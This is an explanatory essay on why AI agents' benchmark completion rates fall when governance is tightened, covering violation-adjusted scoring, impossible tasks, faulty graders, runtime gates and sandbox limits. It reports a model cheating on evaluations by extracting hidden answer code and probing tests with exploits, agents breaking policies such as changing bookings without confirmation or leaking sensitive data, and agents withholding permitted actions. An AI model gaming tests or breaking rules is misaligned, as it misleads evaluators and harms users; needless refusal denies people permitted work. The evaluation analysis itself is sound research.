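# Reading a Fall in Agent Task Completion after Governance Is Tightened

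## What a completion score measures and where governance enters

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It might look up a booking, edit a file or send a payment, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check on each run. They usually report the completion rate, which is the share of runs that pass the check. Agents also work under governance, which means the rules on what they may do and whatever states or enforces those rules. When an organisation tightens the rules, the completion rate often falls, and it can fall for several different reasons.

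Suppose a team runs its airline-service agent once on each of 100 benchmark tasks, and it completes 70. The team then adds two rules: the agent must get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking, and it may not change the cheapest class of ticket. On the same benchmark, the agent now completes 62 tasks. These two scores alone don't show whether the team should keep the rules or fix the agent. If 15 of the original 70 passes involved an unconfirmed change or a change to a ticket that is now off limits, and none of the 62 do, then completions that follow the rules have risen from 55 to 62, and the team should be pleased. If all 70 original passes already followed both rules, the agent now completes eight fewer legitimate tasks, and the team needs to find out why.

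### The parts of an agent benchmark

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the parts of an agent evaluation. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. The agent attempts it in an environment, such as a database or file system, that it reads and changes through its tools. Each attempt is a trial, or run, and a grader, which is a program or another model, decides whether it passed. The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. A score therefore measures the model and harness together, and the harness can affect it greatly. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on 89 command-line tasks without any restrictions. The model passed 71.9% of runs in OpenAI's Codex harness and 34.5% in Grok Build, a competitor's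 harness.

*τ-bench* (2024), a customer-service benchmark, gives each domain a written policy of procedures and restrictions, and databases that the agent can reach only through tools. Each task pairs an instruction for a simulated customer with an answer key, an annotated list of the database changes that a correct run makes. The instructions are written so that the policy allows only one outcome, which means the answer key is correct only for that version of the policy. If the airline team later forbids changes to the cheapest tickets but doesn't update the key, the key will still list those changes as correct.

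An agent passes a τ-bench task if and only if the database ends up matching the expected outcome, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The command-line tasks are graded similarly. Their grader inspects the environment after the run, so a run that hits its time limit can still pass if the work was done by then. Anthropic recommends this kind of grading because, it says, agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee, and requiring a fixed sequence of steps would penalize them for it.

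The recommendation is sensible for measuring skill but less suited to governance, because many rules concern the steps an agent takes. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the violations organisations care about often depend on the sequence of actions. For example, a database read is harmless on its own but may become a leak if the agent then emails an outsider. A grader that looks only at the final state has no record of that sequence. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) documents this gap in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. None of the written checks in the benchmark's retail tasks covers whether the agent authenticated the customer at the right moment or obtained a valid confirmation. In two runs, the agent changed an address without first obtaining confirmation and still earned full marks. A violation can make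 a run fail only if it leaves something wrong in the final state or in whatever else the grader checks.

The completion rate counts all runs that pass the grader. These are either compliant completions, which break no rule, or violating completions, which break at least one.

A completion score also depends on how repeated runs are combined. A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators have the agent attempt each task several times. The most common statistic is the average over all runs. Anthropic also describes a stricter measure, the probability that all *k* runs succeed. An agent that passes three times in four passes three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. The choice of measure affects how bad a fall looks. If every task in the airline benchmark were equally hard and runs were independent, the drop from 70% to 62% would become a drop from 34% to 24% on the three-in-a-row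 measure. The same change in behaviour would lower the average by about a ninth and the stricter score by nearly a third.

### Four places where governance can sit

Governance settings differ in strictness (how much they forbid or make conditional) and in where they act. Where they act matters at least as much as strictness when interpreting a completion score.

The simplest place to put the rules is the prompt, where the team relies on the model to follow them. Kaptein and colleagues, whose paper is conceptual and has no experiments, say such text makes a violating run less likely but contains no mechanism to stop one. Measurements support that description. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 executed violating calls in over 98% of the episodes designed to tempt it when it had no policy to read, and in roughly 13 to 15% when it had one. The policy also made the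 agent withhold about 9% of permitted actions, up from none. The effect can be weaker if the model lacks the facts needed to apply a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt stated general rules but omitted such facts, and violations fell from 286 to 122 of 300 risky runs.

A gate is a check outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action before it runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), for example, compiles a written policy into a gate that decides without consulting a language model. Some gates check only who is acting and the type of action, as ordinary access control does. Others take earlier steps into account or hold an action until a person approves it.

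The operating system or the network enforces limits on the environment, blocking certain operations whichever program attempts them. In Boundary-Bench, the test suite that Davidovich and colleagues built, the strictest setting removes administrator rights, makes system directories read-only and confines traffic to a fixed list of internet domains. A gate can return a message that names the rule, but here the agent gets only a bare error, which a misconfigured server might also produce, and has to work out whether a retry is worthwhile.

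Finally, governance can be applied when a model is trained or served. A developer can train a model to decline certain actions, and a provider can run classifiers over incoming requests and block or reroute some of them. By default, Anthropic reroutes flagged Claude Fable 5 requests to Claude Opus 4.8. In Davidovich and colleagues' runs, Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests, so the score reported for Fable 5 measures a mixture of the two models.

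Where governance enters determines whether the agent itself has changed. An agent is frozen if its model version, prompt, tools and settings are the same in every condition being compared. If a team puts a new gate or network limit around a frozen agent and the score drops, the model cannot have regressed, because its weights and instructions are unchanged. It may well behave differently after a refusal, since the refusal becomes part of its input, but it is still the same model.

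In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) ran six models with no monitoring, with a gate that only logged forbidden calls, and with a gate that blocked them, counting each attempt before the gate acted. Enforcement had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, but the wording of the prompt did affect it. Adding a few sentences that urged either caution or eager use of the tools changed the share of runs free of forbidden attempts by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. Most of the scenarios were requests that an agent should decline, so the result is weak evidence of how a gate affects ordinary work. It does suggest that an external gate leaves a model's tendency to attempt forbidden calls roughly unchanged, whereas new text in the prompt can change it substantially.

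Tighter governance can lower the score, including by making the agent worse at the work itself. *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026) reports that placing a comprehensive governance procedure before the task was neutral or harmful for models with little spare reasoning capacity. One model with 35 billion parameters scored 0.11 lower on one type of task. A single sentence telling the agent to verify its writes did better, raising first-attempt passes from 2 to 4 out of 20, but those numbers are too small to be reliable. Changes to training and serving carry the same risk because they also affect what produces the answers.

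In practice a team may do several of these things at once. For example, it may install a gate and also describe the new rules in the prompt, so that the agent does not waste steps on actions the gate will block. This probably helps the agent, but it means the team can no longer make the frozen comparison.

### Why the score can fall

The table lists the possible causes of a fall such as the one from 70% to 62%, and where each would need to be fixed.

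| Possible cause | What happens in the runs | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|
| Violating completions removed | Runs that used to pass by breaking a rule no longer pass | Nothing |
| Foreclosed tasks | No rule-abiding course of action can complete the task | The task set, or the rule if the work is wanted |
| Graders that miss valid work | The agent finishes by a permitted route and the grader rejects the result | The grader |
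| Correct stops scored as failures | The agent rightly declines or hands over, and only finished work earns a pass | The scoring |
| False refusals | The gate refuses an action that the written policy permits | The gate |
| Permitted work left unfinished | A permitted route exists, but the agent does not find it or runs out of time | The agent, or its time budget |
| A changed agent | A new model version, prompt or serving arrangement lowers performance | The agent |
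| Chance | The runs happened to turn out worse | Nothing; more runs are needed |

The rows can overlap. On a foreclosed task, the best an agent can do is stop and explain why, but a grader that credits only finished work will fail the agent for stopping correctly. τ²-bench avoids part of this problem because, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026), some of its tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to act. A benchmark whose tasks all require action cannot credit a refusal. "False refusal" covers only refusals by a gate. When a model withholds a permitted action because of rules in its own prompt, as in the 9% that *AgentPolicyForge* measured, the cause counts as a changed agent.

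The eight-point fall is a net figure, because stricter rules can also turn failures into passes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) argues that when tools carry out forbidden changes instead of rejecting them, such a change can silently spoil the final state, so blocking it can rescue the task. The airline team may have gained five completions this way and lost thirteen in other ways. A clean record under the new rules would not settle the matter either, since, as Kaptein and colleagues observe, a system that blocks every task has no violations but also no useful output.

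People often underestimate how much completion scores vary by chance. If the before and after results are treated as independent samples of 100 tasks, each run once, the 95% interval around the eight-point fall runs from a fall of about 21 points to a rise of about 5. On that evidence alone, the team could not rule out that the underlying completion rate was unchanged. Comparing the same tasks before and after, with several runs of each, would usually narrow the interval.

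### Two meanings of capability loss

People who see the lower score are likely to say that the agent has lost capability, which can mean two things. One is a regression, in which a change in the agent itself makes it do worse on the old tasks under the old rules. The other is that the agent is as skilled as before but completes fewer tasks because of the new rules, just as a courier who obeys a new speed limit delivers fewer parcels per day without driving any worse. If the airline team lifts its two rules and the frozen agent returns to about 70%, the agent had not lost any skill.

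The distinction is clear in principle, but one complication is that working under constraints requires abilities that a permissive benchmark hardly tests. The most important is recovery, which means finishing the task by a permitted route after an action is refused. An agent that is poor at recovery was just as poor before the rules were tightened, but the old benchmark didn't require it. Its low score under the new rules reveals a real weakness, one that may be worth training away, but doesn't show that the agent has become less capable.

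When the rules are in the prompt, a fall in completion is harder to classify as a loss of skill or not. Deleting the rules should restore the old performance, so the model's weights have lost no skill. But customers use the agent with the rules in place, and if a long procedure distracts it from requests the rules don't cover, it has become less skilled for those customers. The useful comparison is on tasks where the old and new rules permit exactly the same actions, because a fall there cannot come from anything the rules forbid.

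## Completions that broke a rule

Before a team looks for faults in the gate, the grader or the model, it should measure how much of the fall came from losing completions that broke a rule. To do so, it also needs to know whether the agent broke a rule during each run.

### Splitting the completion rate

An evaluator gives each run two flags. The pass flag, *C*, is 1 if the grader passes the run and 0 if it does not. The violation flag, *V*, is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule during the run and 0 if it broke none. Averaging over all runs gives three rates:

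- completion rate = average of *C*
- compliant completions = average of *C* × (1 − *V*)
- violating completions = average of *C* × *V*

The last two add up to the first, both before the team tightens the rules and afterwards. Subtracting the old rates from the new ones therefore gives an identity:

**change in completion rate = change in compliant completions + change in violating completions**

In the opening example, the airline agent's passes fell from 70 to 62. It lost all 15 violating passes and gained 7 compliant ones, so the net change was −8 (+7 − 15).

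The team has to judge both sets of runs against the same rules, normally the new ones. If it judged the old runs by the old rules, those 15 passes would count as compliant, and the whole eight-point fall would look like lost legitimate work.

Removing violating completions can explain a fall no larger than the number of them in the old runs, so the old runs alone are enough to set this limit. The airline team found 15, enough to cover the eight-point fall. If it had found only three, at least five points of the fall would have to come from compliant work that the agent no longer finishes.

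Several papers define the compliant rate under different names. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) calls it Completion under Policy and multiplies each task's completion flag by an indicator that equals 1 when the agent committed no violations. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents whose actions pass through a checking step, calls it the safe success rate and defines it as the average of reward × (1 − violation). Yu and colleagues call it safe completion, the share of runs that pass the benchmark's scorer and contain no violation of the clauses they encoded. All three are the average of *C* × (1 − *V*). *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, similarly divides task success into safe and unsafe success, and reports that robots often reached the goal by moving an object before dealing with whatever was stacked on it.

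The formulas are equivalent, but each benchmark flags breaches using its own rules and detection method. You therefore can't tell which agent is better behaved by comparing a safe completion rate of 48% on one benchmark with a Completion under Policy of 15% on another.

Subtracting the compliant completion rate from the overall completion rate gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task but broke a rule. Sah and colleagues call this the unsafe success rate, and Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HarmonyGuard*, call it the violation. It is easy to misread. *SkillHarness* (2026) defines Completion under Policy in the usual way, but interprets a large gap between it and the success rate as a sign that the agent is "safe but ineffective". By the paper's own formula, a large gap means nearly the opposite, that the agent finished many tasks while breaking the policy.

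A compliance rate, the share of runs without a violation, can't replace Completion under Policy because it also counts runs that failed the task. Chen and colleagues tested several safeguards on 235 ST-WebAgentBench tasks. Without any safeguard, the agent followed the consent rules on 88.7% of tasks, but its Completion under Policy for those rules was 3.4%, so nearly all the compliant runs had failed. In another comparison, they added a checker that read the agent's whole history at every step. Compliance rose from 82.4% to 86.9%, while Completion under Policy fell from 5.2% to 4.2%. They attribute the decline to false alarms, which is plausible, although the difference is only about two tasks.

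### How often completed tasks involve a violation

Levy and colleagues built ST-WebAgentBench because earlier benchmarks for agents that work in a web browser scored only whether the agent finished. The latest version has 375 tasks in three business applications: GitLab, where programmers manage code, the back office of an online shop, and SuiteCRM, a system for customer records. The tasks carry 3,057 policies in all, about eight each. These cover six matters:

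- asking for consent before an irreversible step
- staying within authorised areas
- doing only what the task requires, with no invented data
- putting the organisation's rules above the user's wishes
- resisting planted instructions and protecting sensitive data
- reporting errors openly

The agent receives the policies as text alongside every view of the page. Programs then search the record of the run for breaches, such as visiting a forbidden page or deleting something without first asking for confirmation. A simulated user approves every request, so asking never causes the agent to fail the task.

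Levy and colleagues ran three openly available agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On average, they completed 24.3% of the tasks, and 15.0% without a violation, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a broken rule. AgentWorkflowMemory had the highest completion rate, but it completed only 20% of tasks without a violation, compared with about 34% overall. WebVoyager had the smallest gap, completing 12.8% of tasks overall and 10.3% without a violation. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager seldom getting far enough into a task for the policies to apply, rather than to better compliance.

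Completion under Policy was 18.2% on tasks with one active policy and 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the raw completion rate hardly varied. Completion under Policy fell partly because a run with more policies has more chances to break one. The two groups also contain different tasks, so the comparison can't show the effect of adding policies to a given task. It does show that raw completion rates can be similar for two groups of tasks even when the share completed without breaking a policy is less than half as high in one as in the other.

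GPT-4o is an old model, so these percentages are a poor guide to current agents. A task also counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds, so a task that the agent finishes twice by breaking a rule and once within the rules is recorded as compliant. The 38% is a share of tasks, and the share of individual runs could be higher or lower.

A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint test that the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea completed in June 2026. Three unnamed models used email, calendar, database and file tools to work through 12 scenarios, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund. The risk came from sensitive data in the material the agents worked with, not from an attacker. The handover files for the new employee, for example, also contained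 passwords and health information. Each institute built its own version of the test environment and ran every model ten times on every scenario. A separate model judged the runs against yes-or-no criteria, some about whether the work was correct and some about whether the agent had handled data safely.

The institutes excluded 17 of the 720 runs because they hit a length limit. The published counts for the other 703 add up to 387 runs that met every correctness criterion. Of those, 189 also met every safety criterion, so about half of the fully correct runs included a data-handling failure.

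| Model | Runs counted | Fully correct | Fully correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 236 | 130 (55%) | 43 (18%) |
| B | 235 | 137 (58%) | 95 (40%) |
| C | 232 | 120 (52%) | 51 (22%) |

The three models score about the same on correctness, but when only safe runs count, model B does about twice as well as the others. One scenario shows where the difference comes from. A pushy customer with a late laptop order demands to know who the supplier is and what it charges, which the agent may not reveal. In Singapore's environment, models A and C met all the correctness criteria in every run, but neither had a fully safe run. Model B met all the safety criteria in every run.

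The standard is strict because one missed criterion makes a run unsafe. The models met between 80% and 100% of the individual safety criteria in each set of scenarios. Baek and colleagues recorded a criterion as not applicable if it never came into play. For example, an agent that never sends an email can't leak anything by email. For model C on the Korean scenarios in Korea's environment, 19.1% of the safety criteria were not applicable, which is a reason to read safety scores together with completion scores.

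On Singapore's six scenarios, model B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's test environment and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Because the model and scenarios were the same, the difference of 23 percentage points came from the test set-up and, to some extent, chance. A team that rebuilds its test environment while introducing new rules could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of the rules.

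### A fall in passes that contains a gain

Neither of these tests tightened any rules. They show how much of a score can come from completions that broke a rule, but seeing that part shrink requires running the same agent with and without enforcement. Yu and colleagues did this with NOMOS, their gate compiled from a written policy. They ran the 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench four times without the gate and four times with it, for 456 runs per condition. The agent in both conditions was the same 26-billion-parameter open model. The gate enforced five rules, and when it refused a call, it returned an error naming the rule and the clause so that the agent could try something else.

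To set the violation flag, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of 11 rules by hand and replayed it over the records of both conditions, checking every call that changed data. Using the gate's own rules would have been circular, because a gate that applies its rules correctly lets through no violations of them, however much of the policy those rules leave out.

| Retail runs (456 per condition) | No gate | Gate | Change |
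|---|---|---|---|
| All passes | 239 (52.4%) | 229 (50.2%) | −10 runs, −2.2 points |
| Violating passes | 52 (11.4%) | 11 (2.4%) | −41 runs, −9.0 points |
| Compliant passes | 187 (41.0%) | 218 (47.8%) | +31 runs, +6.8 points |

With the gate, compliant completions rose by 6.8 points (95% interval +2.0 to +11.8), while the overall completion rate fell by 2.2 points (−7.9 to +3.5). The overall rate fell because the benchmark's scorer also counted runs that broke a rule, and the loss of those completions outweighed the gain in compliant ones. A team that tracked only the overall rate might have concluded that the gate did slight harm or had no effect.

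The agent made almost as many data changes with the gate as without it (582 compared with 611), but the number that broke a rule fell from 188 to 40. Total passes also rose on the airline tasks, where a violation more often leaves the final state wrong and so fails the run anyway.

The figure of 31 is net, like the airline team's eight points, so the totals do not establish that 31 violating passes turned into compliant ones. Yu and colleagues searched the transcripts for the source of the ten lost passes and point to the order of steps. The shop allows only one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer change the address. But they add that this happens both with and without the gate, so it is a weak explanation for a difference between the two. The difference is also well within chance.

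### When one "yes" covers several changes

The gain in compliant completions depends heavily on how one reads a single clause in the retail policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before the agent changes anything. Suppose the agent announces two changes, the customer says yes once, and the agent makes both. The checker counts the second change as a violation because the first used up the confirmation. On a more lenient reading, one yes covers everything the agent announced.

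Yu and colleagues recalculated the results from the same runs using the lenient reading. The compliant rate without the gate rises from 41.0% to 47.1%, which corresponds to about 24 violating passes instead of 52. The rate with the gate stays at 47.8%. The gain shrinks to 0.7 points, and its interval, from −4.6 to +5.9, includes zero.

The paper argues that the policy's wording favours the strict reading, and it claims a gain only on that reading and no loss on either. This is a fair account of the evidence, but the gate also enforces the strict reading, so the measure rewards the agent for the habit that the gate imposes. If a shop's managers accept one yes per batch, the shop had about 28 fewer violating passes than the headline count suggests, and the gate mostly makes its customers confirm more often.

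Yu and colleagues discovered the ambiguity when they audited their checker. They gave a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the encoded clauses and asked it to review 160 data changes from the airline and retail runs. It disagreed with the checker on 77 of them, a level of agreement no better than chance for this sample. Yu and colleagues attribute 30 of the disagreements to factual errors by the judge and three to violations that the checker missed, and they left one unresolved. The other 43 were differences of interpretation, 24 of them over whether one yes can cover several changes. A team that let either the checker or the second judge set the violation flag, without an audit, would not have known that its result depended on this question.

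### The same runs under three scoring rules

Reading one clause differently moved the compliant rate by six points, but the choice of how to treat runs that broke a rule can matter far more. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs for the task.

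METR found more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests it would face. METR then calculated the horizon from its data in three ways.

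| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as a robust measurement. A time horizon exaggerates such differences because it depends heavily on a few very long tasks. After discarding the cheating runs, METR had no data for several of these tasks.

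Each of the three treatments uses the flags differently. Counting violating passes as successes gives the ordinary completion rate, and counting them as failures gives Completion under Policy. Discarding them gives the completion rate among the remaining runs, which changes the set of tasks even though it looks neutral. In the airline example, suppose that the 15 violating passes were the only runs in which the agent broke a rule. For the 100 runs from before the team tightened anything, the three rates would then be 70%, 55% and about 65% (55 of 85), respectively.

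So a score can fall even when the agent's behavior stays the same. If the airline team had not changed its agent but had started failing runs that broke a rule, it would have reported a drop of 15 points, nearly twice the fall that started the discussion. To rule this out, the team can rescore the old runs by the new method if it kept a record of every tool call, not just the final results.

### What the two flags leave out

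The violation flag covers only the rules that someone has turned into a check, and a few missing rules can change the measured violation rate substantially. The audit of the NOMOS checker found that it had missed three violations, which were a refund to a card that the policy didn't allow and two exchanges of an item for the identical item. When Yu and colleagues added a rule for each type and recalculated, the share of retail data changes that broke a rule rose from 27.7% to 30.8% without the gate, and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it. The gated figure roughly doubled because the gate had no rule against either action and had let every instance through. The figures for compliant passes above already include this correction.

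There are other gaps, because the compiler drew candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and the checker encodes 11 clauses. If the agent breaks a clause that neither of them contains, the run still counts as a compliant completion. The size of this error may differ between the two conditions, because an agent blocked by a gate may look for another route, and the results would not show whether that route broke an unencoded clause.

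Checks can also report false violations. ST-WebAgentBench compares the text of the agent's request for consent with a required template, using a similarity measure, so an agent that asks properly but in unusual words may be marked as breaking the rule. If a new gate prompts the agent to use the standard wording, its compliant completions could rise even though it treats the user no better.

Failed runs are the larger blind spot. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) sorts runs into four classes by whether they succeeded and whether they were safe. This at least separates harmful failures from harmless ones, but it doesn't explain the harmless ones. With the gate in place, 227 of the 456 retail runs failed, and the success and safety flags cannot separate correct stops from false refusals (which Yu and colleagues examined separately) or from the other causes listed earlier.

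Tasks that the new rules have made impossible are even harder to spot, because they do not reduce compliant completions. When the team judges its old runs by the new rules, every earlier pass on such a task was a violating one. The lost passes are therefore counted in the violating term, together with passes on tasks that the agent could still complete by a permitted route. If the organisation wanted the impossible tasks done, it has lost useful work, even though that loss is counted as violations removed.

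## Impossible tasks and graders that miss valid work

In the airline example, a task that asks for a change to the cheapest class of ticket becomes impossible, or foreclosed, once the team forbids such changes. The completion score counts runs on foreclosed tasks, and valid work that a grader rejects, as ordinary failures. The team can find either problem only by examining the tasks and the graders. Davidovich and colleagues examined both for Boundary-Bench before they interpreted any agent's results.

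### The Boundary-Bench experiment

Davidovich and colleagues released Boundary-Bench with a preprint in August 2026. The code is public. They all work at Accomplish AI, which also paid for the runs, so the results still need an outside check.

They tested 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policy levels, for 9,612 scored runs. At the lowest level, the agent has administrator rights, open internet access and a writable file system. The middle level removes the administrator rights. The strictest level also makes system directories read-only and limits internet access to a fixed list of 205 domains that developers commonly use. The operating system enforces every level, and nobody tells the agent about the limits.

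Davidovich and colleagues took the list of domains largely from the defaults of a commercial coding product and added none to suit the tasks. The benchmark's own solutions use 30 domains, and 21 of them are not on the list. A list fitted to the benchmark would have left more tasks possible, but it would have imitated company policy poorly, because companies don't write their policies to fit a benchmark.

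### Which tasks are still possible

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes the benchmark's previous version, 2.0, in which each task has its own environment, a human-written solution and tests. Davidovich and colleagues began their audit by replaying each solution under the strictest policy, and 50 of the 89 still passed.

For the other 39 tasks, they tried to write new solutions using only permitted operations, and succeeded for 32. One task needs a language model that the original solution downloads from Hugging Face, which is not on the list. The new solution downloads identical files from an Amazon storage address that is on it. Other solutions unpack software into the agent's own workspace instead of installing it for the whole machine.

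If they had stopped after the replay, they would have declared 39 tasks impossible, more than five times the correct number. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) show the same problem on a smaller scale in *What Counts as the Same Task?*. They modelled 16 simple workflows, such as paying an invoice, each with a main route and an approved backup, and made six versions of each. The saved solution failed on 48 of the 96 versions, but in 32 of those 48 the backup could still reach the goal. They could be sure because their models were small enough to search exhaustively, which nobody can do for a real computer.

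Davidovich and colleagues therefore checked the instructions of the remaining seven tasks for demands that the policy rules out. In six of them, the agent must write to a protected location. One of these, build-pov-ray, requires putting a graphics program in a system directory that the policy makes read-only. In the seventh, count-dataset-tokens, the agent must count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a particular dataset. This requires a file that, according to Davidovich and colleagues, is available only from Hugging Face's own servers.

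Two other benchmarks set a similar standard and do not treat an agent's failure as proof that a task is impossible. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) requires a demonstrated permitted solution to label a task feasible, and a stated constraint to label it blocked. *HERA* (2026) also requires a check for other permitted approaches.

### The effect on the measured loss

Removing the seven foreclosed tasks from both conditions makes every agent's drop in completion rate smaller, by 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points. The table shows the drop from no policy to the strictest policy for five of the 12 agents.

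| Model | Loss on all 89 tasks | Loss on the 82 possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.3 points | 13.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.6 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.7 points | 3.2 points |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.1 points | 2.4 points |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest loss of the 12 models, and about a quarter of it disappears. About two-thirds disappears for Grok 4.5, which had the smallest loss. Its remaining loss is six passes in 246 runs, which could be chance.

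Seven tasks can matter this much because they were easy. The published success rates imply that, without a policy, the agents passed them in 221 of 252 runs, or 88%, compared with 72% on the other tasks. Removing administrator rights alone cut the 221 passes to 28. Even a simple policy can make tasks impossible if the people who wrote them assumed that every agent would be an administrator.

### Checks that look in the wrong place

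Davidovich and colleagues also reviewed the runs that failed even though the agent had reached the stated goal. In five tasks, they traced the failures to a check that required an incidental detail that the policy blocked and the task had never asked for.

The clearest case is sqlite-with-gcov. In this task, the agent must build the database program SQLite in a named folder and make it available on the PATH, the list of folders that the system searches when someone types a program's name. Agents without administrator rights built the program and added it to their own PATH. The grader searched only the administrator's PATH, so it failed all 36 runs. A repaired grader that also looks in the named folder passes 80.6% of them. Without the policy, the agents passed 97.2%. The policy therefore lowers the pass rate by about 17 points, rather than the 97 points measured with the original grader.

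All 36 runs of mcmc-sampling-stan failed under both the original and the repaired grader. The task asks for a statistical analysis in the programming language R, using an add-on package that agents usually fetch from a site outside the list. The agents found the package elsewhere, and their estimates were correct in 34 of the 36 runs. But each agent had put the package in a private folder and pointed only its own script there. The runs failed because two of the grader's checks open a fresh R session, which could not find the package. Davidovich and colleagues' own solution passes because it includes a small wrapper that directs any R session to the right folder.

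They count these runs as real failures, which is debatable. Without the policy, agents install the package for the whole machine, so any R session can find it, and 88.9% of runs pass without the agent having to consider whether other sessions can use the package. Under the policy, making it available to them becomes a separate step. The agents left the job unfinished if a colleague needs to rerun the analysis, but if the user only wanted the estimates, the grader is still too strict and the policy did almost no harm on this task.

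One of the other three repairs recovered 19.4% of the runs on a task that agents pass 61.1% of the time without the policy. The remaining two changed no results.

The published figures are detailed enough to break down the average loss across all 12 agents. The agents passed 2,360 of 3,204 runs without a policy and 1,903 under the strictest policy, a drop of 457 passes, or about 14 percentage points.

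| Where the passes went | Passes lost | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Seven foreclosed tasks | 203 | 44% |
| Valid work that the original graders rejected | 36 | 8% |
| Everything else | 218 | 48% |

So about half of the apparent damage came from a mismatch between the benchmark and the policy, and would have appeared however well the agents adapted. The other half includes permitted work that agents got wrong or ran out of time on, and some of it is probably chance. The split also depends on the judgement about the R task's 32 lost passes in the last row. Counting those as the grader's fault would raise the benchmark's share to nearly 60%.

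The grader accounts for more of the fall for some agents than it does on average. Grok 4.5 lost six passes on the possible tasks, and two or three of those were on sqlite-with-gcov, where the original grader failed every agent.

### How to repair a grader without weakening it

Davidovich and colleagues allowed repairs to the graders only if they widened what the grader accepts, without changing the task's instructions or removing a substantive check. They then used the same repaired grader to score the runs at every policy level. If a team relaxed a check only for the restricted runs, it would be comparing scores from two different tests and would underestimate how much the policy reduces task completion. The researchers also kept the original verdicts, so others can see what each repair changed.

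A grader fault distorts the before-and-after comparison only if the policy changes how often the fault matters. The SQLite check did almost no harm while agents had administrator rights, which helps explain why an earlier clean-up missed it. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with no security policy in force and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks (*Benchmarks as Software*). Their fixes became version 2.1 and raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed the ranking. A Terminal-Bench (2026) release note lists excessive sensitivity to network and security settings among the faults. Davidovich and colleagues started from the cleaned version and found five more graders to repair. A team that tightens its rules should therefore audit its graders again under the new rules, even if they worked well before.

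Graders that are too strict are harder to expose than graders that are too lenient. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) explains why, using SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which agents fix reported problems in real software. A single wrong fix that passes proves that a test is too weak, but a fix that fails may be wrong, so someone has to compare it with what the task asked for before concluding that the test is too strict. In one task, the only requirement in the report is that a date field should not crash when it receives a huge number, but a fix passes only if the response is one exact string that appears nowhere in the report.

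Aggarwal and Hu used two language models as judges, which flagged overly strict tests in 23% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed fixes passed. Some of these fixes are probably wrong, because loosening a test lets some work through whether or not the test was too strict. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes on those tasks also passed.

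The SQLite repair may carry a little of this risk. The task asks for the program to be on the PATH, but the repaired check appears to accept a copy in the named folder even if the agent never put it on any PATH. To guard against this, a team can test whether its graders accept valid work and reject invalid work, as *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, does. Its builders use the task's requirements to decide the correct verdict on each sample submission before running the grader. After repairs, the graders passed all 96 reference solutions and all 85 alternative solutions tested, and rejected all 21 empty submissions.

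Many published graders would not do so well. *Veritas* (2026) ran prepared answers through official graders and found that those for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted a corrupted output. The language model that grades MCP-Atlas rejected a correct answer because it was worded differently on 47 of 500 tasks, and gave different verdicts on identical input on 72. With a grader like that, a team could see individual tasks flip from pass to fail after a rule change that had no effect on the agent. The balance between accepting wrong work and rejecting valid work varies. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 grader defects in a suite for rebuilding old software, of which 24 rejected valid work and two accepted wrong work.

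### Weak points of the audit

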